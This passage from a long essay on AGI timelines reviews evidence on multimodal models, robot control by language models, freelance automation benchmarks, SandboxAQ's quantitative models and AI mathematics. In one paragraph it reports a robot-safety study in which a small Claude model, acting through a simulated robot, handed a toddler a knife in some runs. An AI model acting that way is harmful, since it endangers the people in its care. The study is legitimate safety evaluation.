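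For images, the measured benefit of joint training is limited. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared joint training with separate encoders across 457 models. Separate encoders had no inherent advantage, and joint training did better mainly in the smaller models.

It would matter more for timelines if pictures or sound made a model better at text. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* uses the term cross-modal transfer for this hope that learning from one kind of data improves performance on another. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data and fitted a formula for the loss on a mixture of two of them:

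$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

L_i and L_j are the losses of models trained on one kind of data alone, and N and D mean the same as in the Chinchilla formula. C is the most that combining the two kinds can reduce the loss. The last two terms measure how far the two kinds compete for the network's capacity, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. A mixture that helps a large model can therefore hurt a small one. As a check, the team trained a model with 30 billion parameters on speech and text, and it had lower loss than the corresponding single-type models. Better prediction of a transcript may do little for reasoning, though.

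The evidence of transfer from text to action is stronger. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robotics evaluation company Playground, compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their scores on coding benchmarks and their skill at controlling robots. The models control robots by writing code, so some correlation is unsurprising.

### Tests of sight and spatial reasoning

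In 2024 the leading models did surprisingly badly on simple visual tasks. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) asked four of them whether two circles overlapped, how often two lines crossed, or which letter in a word had a ring around it. They averaged about 58% on these questions, which people find trivial. *Thinking in Space* (Yang et al., 2024) tested models on more than 5,000 questions about sizes, distances and routes in 288 videos of indoor scenes. People scored 79% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Prompting the models to reason step by step in words didn't help, but having them make a map of the room first improved their judgement of distance.

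Those models are long out of use. Chartography tests how well models read charts without tools. Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 73.4% on it, up from 44.8% for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra score within three points of Fable 5.2. Reading a chart is still much easier than keeping track of a room while moving through it.

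### Spiegel's argument that understanding comes from acting

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that gluing modalities together will not produce human-level AGI in the near term, because understanding depends on interaction with a physical environment. His argument rests partly on his definition of AGI, which requires the ability to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Spiegel concludes that some problems can't be reduced to manipulating symbols, since one can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper but can't wash dishes that way.

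He then has to explain why language models seem to know so much about the world. His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". A person rejects it because she knows how big fridges are. A model could reject it with a rule of grammar that allows "the apple" to be in "the fridge" but not the reverse. Given enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of objects without representing size.

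The best-known evidence against him comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on about 20 million lists of legal moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top choice for the next move was illegal only about once in ten thousand predictions. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when they applied it to an untrained network.

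Spiegel objects that a list of moves determines the position of every disc, whereas no description in words captures everything about a kitchen. He also notes that later analysis found the network relied on rough rules, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list. That rule fails in any game where someone plays B4 after A4. He thinks training on the next token will always favour such shortcuts over a real model of the world when the shortcuts are easier to learn.

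Li and colleagues also edited the network, and the results weaken the objection about shortcuts. They altered its internal activity so that the probe detected a different disc on one square, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. So the network did represent the board and use it to predict moves. But it computed the board's contents by rough rules, which is a reason to expect mistakes in unusual games, like those the taxi-route model made when it had to take a detour.

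Spiegel's point about kitchens is sound, but it is a reason to add cameras to language models, so his essay also needs an argument against multimodal models. He gives several. An image can have many correct captions, and many different movements can correctly carry out an instruction, so pulling matched pairs towards a single point, as CLIP does, oversimplifies how they relate. Newer models avoid that step but still leave much of the detail of each concept to separate decoders for text and images, which he thinks makes concepts inconsistent. Finally, training on human data teaches a model the concepts people already have, but not how to form new ones. He would use one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

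People who think text alone could be enough start from the same facts as Spiegel, but they argue that a network that predicts physics textbooks and witness statements very well must model whatever produced them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) offers some support. It found that as networks trained separately on text and on images get better, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. But this likeness reached only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, so if the two kinds of network are converging, they are still far apart.

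### Generated video and generated worlds

Video generators have to predict the world, even though they don't act in it. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a generator can solve problems it was never trained for. They gave Veo 3 a still image and an instruction, and judged the video it produced. In 18,384 videos covering 62 kinds of task, Veo 3 found edges, separated objects from their background, showed how things float or fall, and drew routes through mazes. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a correct route at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

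Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because if every maze were equally hard, a model that succeeded on one try in seven would reach 78%. A robot or planner would also need to know which attempt succeeded. The result does contradict the idea that a network must act before it can learn anything about physical cause and effect. It fits equally well with LeCun's view that a network can learn most of this by watching, though he would have the network predict representations, whereas Veo 3 generates pixels.

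Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world that a user can move through at 24 frames a second. It keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes and preserves details that have gone out of view for about a minute. DeepMind has let a software agent pursue goals inside these worlds, which is a simulated version of the interactive learning Spiegel asks for. In early 2026, Google opened a prototype to subscribers, and its sister company Waymo adapted Genie 3 to simulate rare driving situations. However, an agent can learn only what the generator gets right, and a generated world provides little information about exactly how hard to grip a wet glass.

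Robot developers have also built world action models, which predict future video along with the robot's movements. These models do not yet outperform the alternatives. On the RoboDojo benchmark of September 2026, the best world action model, OpenWAM-α, completed 12% of trials.

### Language models that control robots

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (October 2026) describes the usual weakness of specialised robot models, which work near their training data but generalise poorly to new tasks and places. It tested GPT-6 Astra on five benchmarks as an alternative. A month earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had compared Astra with 40 specialised models in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, using RoboDojo, which simulates two-armed manipulation. At every turn, Astra received three camera views and the position of the arms, and wrote out where each hand should go, at what angle,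 and whether to grip. Ordinary software with no learned parts turned this into joint movements. Astra came first over 42 tasks with 50 trials each.

| Success rate by type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best specialised model overall |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
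| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** |

Astra won by understanding what to do. It solved equations by arranging objects in 40% of trials, while no specialised model ever did. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while the best specialised model completed it 90% of the time. When building a tower, Astra tended to fail physically. In one trial, it knocked over the blocks while reaching for the next one. The comparison favours Astra a little, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task but didn't give one to the specialised models. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had the same description and succeeded in only 0.9% of trials.

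Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at 64.9% on simulated RoboDojo tasks, and Astra at 29.8%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra reached 81.9% when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the normal number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success, because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. A real robot has less room to retry, because it can break things or wear out, and the scene can change while the model is deciding.

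This progress is a problem for Spiegel's prediction, since motion planning was one of the abilities he said multimodal scaling would not deliver. One could reply that Astra partly follows his advice. It uses the same output, text, for conversation and for moving an arm. There is also some doubt about how much it has practised. The related-work survey in *JustRUA* (2026) describes general-purpose models that control robots with no robot training at all, but Playground suspects that the laboratories now fine-tune their models for robots. In Playground's index, the odds that model A outscores model B on a benchmark are

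$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

where R is a model's rating. The newest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which is about nine times the odds. If fine-tuning explains the difference, practice at acting does matter, as Spiegel says, but developers can add it to a language model.

Household work remains difficult. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models controlling a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice episodes per task, then attempted the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and played every melody correctly on a toy piano. The models did badly at loading a dishwasher, LeCun's example of a job any ten-year-old can do, and put in a total of five dishes in 90 attempts. None of them got any laundry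 into the washing machine.

Speed is another obstacle. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot needed 250 calls to the model for a 30-second walk. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total, and the simulator had to be paused while the model responded. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's data, the top language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, but only a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The faster estimate relies on only three months of progress, so the slower one deserves substantial weight in forecasts of useful household robots.

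The model doesn't have to control every movement, though. A team in Shanghai had Claude Opus 5.5 develop robot programs in advance, then ran them without the model. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 physical trials across eight tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). *VICTR* (2026) recommends Astra as a planner but finds that robot-specific models are still better at physical execution. A forecaster whose definition of AGI allows a language model to be combined with other software can count these successes as progress towards it.

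The best recent evidence for Spiegel concerns judgement more than dexterity. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then acted out with a simulated robot. In text the models almost always behaved well. With the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Haiku could presumably have explained why toddlers shouldn't have knives, but that knowledge did not help when it had to recognise the situation through a camera.

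### Freelance projects as a test of mixed media

The more relevant test for a cognitive milestone is mental work that mixes pictures, sound, video and three-dimensional objects. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance commissions of this sort. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects, totalling over 6,000 hours of professional work, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and the deliverables span 72 file types.

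An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must finish the job alone. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Projects get no partial credit, so an otherwise good animation with one unusable scene fails.

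Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge didn't work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two makers, reports that the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Grading a building design properly requires opening the 3D model and looking around it. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

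The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, set by Fable 5. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, completing 99 of the 240 projects. Some of the rise up to July came from better conditions. Agents now get up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when they need one, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models, because its tokens cost more.

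Better eyesight can't be the main reason for the latest jump, as Anthropic's figures for four models show.

| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart reading (Chartography) | 44.8% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Robot control (RoboDojo, simulated) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 29.8% | 64.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 41.3% |

Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but completes half as many freelance projects. The difference probably has more to do with planning, checking and persistence than with reading charts. Models also don't need to produce images or sound directly. Fable 5 accepts text and images but outputs only text, as *Behold Mythos!* notes, so it makes videos and 3D models by writing code and operating software.

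The published examples of failures date from July and involve Fable 5. Its redesigned engagement ring looked good at first glance but had crude rounded prongs that no jeweller would deliver. Its floor plan and its animated advertisement for a tree surgeon were better than earlier models' attempts but still below professional quality. The Center for AI Safety also lists transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as jobs that a skilled person can do quickly but the models cannot do. Success did not fall as the time a professional needed for a job increased.

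Music and live games both depend on following sound or motion continuously, which is hard for a model that receives still images and text, so the multimodal objection still has some force for mental work of this kind. But it is a poor basis for predicting a late date, because the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months without a new basic design. A sceptic who places a cognitive milestone after 2035 needs to explain why the remaining 141 projects should take so much longer.

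## SandboxAQ's large quantitative models

Jack Hidary, chief executive of SandboxAQ, thinks language is the wrong starting point for using AI to develop new drugs or better batteries. He is more interested in that work than in jobs that produce a file, such as the floor plans and animations in the Remote Labor Index. SandboxAQ, which Alphabet spun off in 2022, sells what it calls large quantitative models (LQMs), which are trained on equations, simulations and measurements instead of text.

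In *After ChatGPT, what's the next evolution of AI?*, Hidary (2024) argues that language models suit jobs like summarising and customer service, but that designing a material or managing financial risk needs a quantitative model. He adds that language models could run out of training text by 2028, whereas simulations can produce an almost endless supply of data. In ITPro's *Why SandboxAQ thinks large quantitative models have immense enterprise potential*, Stefan Leichenauer, the company's vice-president of engineering, says that someone could read the whole internet without learning how to build next-generation batteries.

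Leichenauer is right about batteries, but a quantitative model doesn't contain the answer either until someone runs a simulation or experiment. A language model connected to the same simulator can get the same result. His example shows that AI needs new data to make discoveries, but it gives no reason to replace the language model that reads the data.

### Whether the claim is about industry or AGI

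Hidary's argument is about industry. In Bloomberg's *Beyond LLMs*, he says that "80 plus percent" of GDP is "quantitative, not language-oriented", and predicts that companies will use language and quantitative models side by side. Leichenauer applies the idea to AGI. He told The Deep View in an interview that a system able to do everything "probably looks kind of like an LQM".

A forecaster could accept everything Hidary says about industry without changing her AGI date. Leichenauer's prediction is relevant to the date, but he defines LQMs so broadly that the prediction rules out very little. He describes an LQM as a set of linked modules, some of which may be language models, and says the idea is "not a rejection of LLMs". If AGI turned out to be a language model that calls equation solvers, he could fairly say he had predicted it.

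Both men have a large commercial interest in the argument. *This $5.6 billion Google AI spinoff invents new products from numerical data* (Brady, 2025) gives the company's valuation in its title, and SandboxAQ says it has raised just under $1 billion in total. Its investors include Google and Yann LeCun, so his public praise for quantitative AI is not independent support.

Hidary gave no source for the 80% figure. In a May press release, SandboxAQ (2026) valued the "quantitative economy" at over $50 trillion, also without explaining how it got the number. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so $50 trillion would be less than half of it. The 80% may come from a company chart in Luxembourg Trade & Invest's *Crossroads*, which puts whole industries, including financial services and energy, in "LQM territory". Adding up industries that way could produce a very high share, but it would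 count everyone at a bank as doing quantitative work. Hidary himself assigns a bank's emails, documents and customer service to language models. The 80% is a marketing claim and provides little evidence of how much work language models can do.

### How the modules work together

Leichenauer's main example of an LQM is a search for a new drug. A neural network trained on past experiments suggests a promising molecule, but its guesses are unreliable far from the data it has seen. A slower program then solves physical equations for that molecule, and the result becomes a new training example. In symbols, each round of the search is

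$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\, a(x; f_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = S(x_{t+1})$$

Here f_t is the network after t rounds, S is the solver, and a(x; f_t) scores how useful it would be to examine molecule x next, for example because the network rates it highly or because its prediction for x is very uncertain. The program adds the pair (x, y) to the training data, retrains the network and starts again. Computer scientists call this active learning and used it long before SandboxAQ existed.

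The company's best-known result comes from work with Stanley Prusiner's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Leichenauer, the laboratory had spent a year physically testing 250,000 molecules and found about 25 candidates. SandboxAQ then searched 5.5 million molecules by computer in about a month and recommended 7,000 for testing. The hit rate among those was 30 times higher, which works out at about 21 candidates, nearly as many as before with about one thirty-sixth of the physical tests.

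Hidary's 2024 article gives the improvement as 50 to 100 times, so the exact figure is uncertain. The comparison is with physically testing molecules, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from SandboxAQ's method and how much from computational screening in general. Hidary does say that other computational tools had failed on the problem.

### AQAffinity step by step

AQAffinity, which SandboxAQ released in January 2026, predicts how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. One measure of this is the dissociation constant K_d, the concentration of drug at which half the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. A lower K_d means tighter binding. It is related to the energy of binding by

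$$\Delta G = RT \ln K_d$$

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. (K_d is in moles per litre.) At room temperature, a tenfold change in K_d corresponds to only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, so a small error in the energy makes the predicted concentration badly wrong.

The model takes two text strings as input, the protein's amino acid sequence and the drug's structure in SMILES notation, in which aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. A language model could read the same strings, which slightly weakens the claim that language is the wrong starting point. The two differ in what they learn to predict from the strings.

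According to SandboxAQ's *AQAffinity* (2026), a separate model, OpenFold3, first turns the strings into a list of numbers for each part of the protein and drug, and another for each pair of parts. It uses these lists to generate a three-dimensional structure of the two molecules together. AQAffinity uses the structure to discard everything far from where the drug binds, and adds the estimated distances between the remaining parts. More network layers process the pairs, and a final layer outputs the predicted affinity. At its release, the model had no output for the simpler question of whether a molecule binds at all.

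The training data came from ChEMBL, BindingDB and PubChem, three public collections of laboratory measurements. SandboxAQ's *Binding Affinity Prediction* also mentions SAIR, the company's own set of about a million protein-drug pairs with 5.2 million predicted structures, but its measurements come from ChEMBL and BindingDB too. Training on predicted structures is risky. Hsu, Grevtsev and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI-Predicted Complexes Teach Machine Learning to Compute Drug Binding Affinity?* that the benefit depends critically on their quality.

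AQAffinity therefore learns binding strength from experiments and doesn't solve any physical equations to predict it. The method that does is free energy perturbation, which rests on a formula Robert Zwanzig published in 1954:

$$\Delta G_{A\to B} = -k_B T \,\ln \left\langle \exp\!\left(-\frac{U_B-U_A}{k_B T}\right)\right\rangle_A$$

U_A and U_B are the energies of the system with drug A and with drug B, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and the angle brackets mean an average over the positions the atoms take in a simulation with drug A. Chemists do the calculation once in water and once in the protein, and the difference shows which drug binds more tightly. The calculation can take a day of computing per compound. SandboxAQ says AQAffinity is about 1,000 times faster, which would cut a day to about a minute and a half, but the company took that figure from tests of an earlier model called Boltz-2.

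SandboxAQ tested AQAffinity on two proteins from CASP16, a prediction contest, and called the performance "already good". One of the proteins differed by a single mutation from a protein in the training data. The company then chose two harder test sets in which neither the proteins nor the drugs closely resembled the training examples. Both AQAffinity and Boltz-2 did significantly worse on these. All four tests used existing measurements, so none involved checking predictions with new laboratory experiments.

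The weak results on unfamiliar proteins matter more than the good ones, because Hidary's case for LQMs is that they can work where existing data runs out. SandboxAQ sensibly recommends its slower, physics-based software for the hardest targets, but this means the learned model has the same weakness on unfamiliar cases that critics find in language models.

### What is new about the category

AQAffinity belongs to a line of scientific models that began outside SandboxAQ.

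| Model | Year | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | The shape of a single protein chain |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | The shape of proteins together with other molecules |
| OpenFold3 | 2025 | The same as AlphaFold 3, with open code and weights |
| Boltz-2 | 2025 | Shape and binding strength |
| AQAffinity | 2026 | Binding strength, using OpenFold3 for the shape |

AlphaFold could show how molecules fit together but not how strongly they bind, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model*. *Boltz-2*, by Passaro, Corso and colleagues, added a prediction of binding strength. In SandboxAQ's *Introducing AQAffinity*, the developers call their module "a direct replication" of the one in Boltz-2. Their contribution was to connect the module to OpenFold3 and release the training code and details of the data. This is useful to other researchers,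 but it is not a new kind of AI.

In an independent test, Cecchini and Sinenka (2026), in *Rise of AI Technologies in Virtual Screening*, used Boltz-2 to re-rank molecules that earlier computer searches had picked out for ten drug targets, and compared its choices with laboratory binding tests. Its success rate was twice that of any other re-ranking method they used. AQAffinity may do as well, but it gets its structures from a different model, so it would have to be tested separately.

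AQCat, SandboxAQ's model for catalysts, fits Hidary's description better. It predicts adsorption energy, a measure of how strongly a molecule sticks to a catalyst's surface:

$$E_{\text{ads}} = E_{\text{surface + molecule}} - E_{\text{surface}} - E_{\text{molecule}}$$

SandboxAQ says it generates training data for its models with quantum chemistry calculations. AQCat also accounts for electron spin, which affects magnetic metals such as iron, and SandboxAQ published the research in a peer-reviewed journal in June 2026. But chemists were already training networks to imitate quantum calculations, so this too is an advance within scientific machine learning. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, fits the company's definition of a large quantitative model because it learned from decades of atmospheric records. AlphaFold 2 also fits, and it came out before SandboxAQ became an independent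 company. "Large quantitative model" is mostly a new name for this kind of work, and the newest part is the attempt to sell many such models as one platform.

### General models and specialised ones

Cecchini and Sinenka compared Boltz-2 with other screening methods, and SandboxAQ compared AQAffinity with Boltz-2. Neither comparison gives a score for a general language model on the same molecules, so the size of the specialised models' advantage is unclear. The evidence is better on what general models do when they can choose their tools.

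Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes Claude designing small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude did this by running open-source design and structure models, with up to $10,000 of computing for each target. This supports Hidary on a practical point, since the specialised models were better at predicting molecules, and even a leading language model used them instead of predicting the shapes itself. However, an unreleased general-purpose model then rewrote the code of more than 30 such models in under four weeks and made them about four times faster on average.

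General models can also do heavy quantitative work in physics. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field. He chose one that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed to require too much computation in practice. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude completed it within about a month. This is evidence against the idea that a model which starts from language can't handle serious quantities. It is weaker evidence about drug development, because the equations of von Hippel's theory fully determine the answer to his problem, while a drug's effect in the body depends on biology that nobody can yet simulate in full.

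### Calling a quantitative model from Claude

In May 2026 SandboxAQ began offering its models through Claude. Before that, companies had to hire specialised scientists and write complex code to use them, according to *SandboxAQ Wants to Make Its Models Easier to Use–Via Claude* (Gormley, 2026). The first was AQCat, which SandboxAQ opened to all users of Claude Science, Anthropic's research product, in August. Google also planned to sell the models for use with Gemini, according to Bloomberg's *Google Cloud to Offer Specialist AI Models for Science Research* (2026).

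The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a language model to send requests to other software. For example, a chemist might ask in plain English which of 2,000 molecules are most likely to block a protein. Claude then sends the protein and molecules in the right format to AQPotency, a drug-screening model that Pharmaceutical Technology lists among those available in Claude. For each molecule, AQPotency returns a predicted potency, an uncertainty estimate, and a score for whether the molecule is similar enough to the training data for the prediction to be trustworthy. SandboxAQ says this takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Claude then explains the ranking and can suggest what to test next.

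The uncertainty estimate is a good feature, though it fits poorly with the company's slogan that industries "don't need probability. They need precision." If AQPotency gives a molecule a high potency but a poor similarity score, Claude has to warn the chemist, because reporting only the potency would be misleading.

### Whether a system that needs a simulator is general

A chemist can't work out binding energies in her head either, and nobody thinks her less intelligent for using software. She still has to choose a useful question and a suitable program, and recognise when the result makes no sense. If a language model can do those things as well as she can, its reliance on AQPotency is no reason to deny that it is general. The Hendrycks definition requires even less, because its standard is a well-educated adult, who usually can't predict binding strength even with software.

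One weakness of the comparison is that scientists built the simulators and can build another when a new field has none. A language model that works only where people have already supplied a tool is less general than the profession it imitates, even if it matches any single chemist. A fair test would be to give it measurements from a field with no ready-made model and see whether it can construct one that predicts new experiments. Making 30 existing models faster is an easier task. Researchers are already working on the harder one. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl discuss how AI is starting to change the way scientists build models.

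Specialised quantitative models already exist and general models can call them, so even a forecaster who thinks AGI must include them has little reason to push back her date. Milestones that require actual cures or materials face a longer delay. AQAffinity did worst on proteins unlike those in its training data, and laboratories have to supply more measurements of such proteins. A forecast that includes new drugs should allow time for those measurements and for clinical trials, whichever kind of model proposes the molecules.

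## Mathematics with and without symbolic components

Gary Marcus thinks language models make mistakes with quantities because they can't reliably follow rules. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Mathematics is a good test of this idea because one wrong step invalidates a proof, however fluent the rest is. If language models need a separate component for reasoning, they should do poorly at mathematics without one.

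### Marcus's argument and predictions

The argument is older than language models. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus describes a small network trained to copy binary numbers. Every training number was even, so its last digit was 0. When given 1111, the network output 1110. A person who sees the same examples picks up the rule f(x) = x, where the variable x can stand for any number. The network had instead learned each digit separately, and it had learned to output 0 for the last one. Marcus concluded that reasoning requires operations on variables, which ordinary computer programs have built in.

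In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus argued that larger networks would not become reliable reasoners without symbolic components. That year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also listed five things AI would be unable to do in 2029. One was translating any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus recalls another prediction, from 2024, that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

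### AlphaGeometry's loop

The first big successes of 2024 followed his recipe. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind built from a small language model and a symbolic engine. The engine starts with the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules of geometry until it can deduce nothing new. Suppose the engine must prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, and it gets stuck. The language model then adds a point, such as the midpoint D of BC. The engine runs again and finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. If the proof is still incomplete, the model adds another point.

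The engine also produced the training data. It drew random figures, deduced everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. Any point that a proof used but the theorem didn't mention became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million proofs without using human solutions, and about nine million of them included at least one such point. Trinh and colleagues tested the parts separately on 30 Olympiad problems.

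| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine accounts for most of the results here. Later in 2024, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* strengthened that impression. Sinha and colleagues combined the engine's methods with an algebraic technique from the 1970s and solved 21 of the problems on a laptop, with no neural network.

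### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Fixed rules alone achieve more in geometry than in most areas of mathematics. For algebra and number theory, DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs exactly. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, but it doesn't suggest which step to try next.

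Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how AlphaProof was built around that checker. A version of Google's Gemini first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. For each one, AlphaProof tries to find either a proof or a disproof, so even a bad translation gives it something to practise on. Lean reports the current state, meaning the known facts and what remains to prove. A network suggests tactics, which are single moves such as splitting a claim about whole numbers into an even case and an odd case. Lean runs the tactic and either rejects it or returns a new state. The search chooses among tactics with a refined version of the rule that DeepMind had used for chess and Go:

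$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right]$$

Q(s,a) measures how well the search has gone so far after tactic a in state s, and π is the probability the network gives that tactic. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the tactic there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for tactics that the network rates highly but the search has barely explored. When a proof is complete, the program trains the network on it. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates easier and related variants and trains on those before trying again.

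Rejecting bad steps matters a great deal in long arguments. If a network gets each step right 99% of the time, an unchecked 500-step proof is entirely correct only 0.7% of the time. With a checker that catches every error immediately, the same network needs about 505 attempted steps to finish. This is a good answer to LeCun's old complaint that errors compound from token to token, but only where a checker exists.

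At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, at the silver-medal level and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

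A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried general reasoning models on the 2025 problems. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, kept the symbolic component and wrote its proofs in Lean. It also solved five problems, so the proof checker no longer gave a visible advantage, at least on these problems.

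This is the hardest mathematical result for Marcus to reconcile with his view. His best defence is that symbolic tools may have helped during training. Google trained its model partly on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions with some general hints. If a proof checker graded some of the model's training attempts, then symbolic tools helped it learn to reason even though it didn't use them in the exam. That would be a much weaker claim than his original one, because a system that learns to reason from a checker and then reasons without it doesn't have a separate reasoning component.

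### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems require ingenuity but only school mathematics. Epoch AI built FrontierMath in 2024 to test more advanced mathematics, with several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Each has a definite, hard-to-guess answer that a program can check. The best models at first solved under 2%. A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%, though Epoch measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI eventually released.

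In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The best score on it was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Epoch's standard test lets a model write and run Python code, so Marcus could cite these scores as support for his position. FrontierMath also grades only the final answer, so a model can compute a hundred cases, spot a pattern and answer correctly without being able to prove the result. The new theorems of 2026 are more useful evidence about whether models can write proofs.

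### A conjecture about distances

The first of these, in May, concerned how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only very slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no machinery for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the argument. Tim Gowers, a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had drawn on some difficult human mathematics, but he didn't think any human deserved credit for the solution.

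### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

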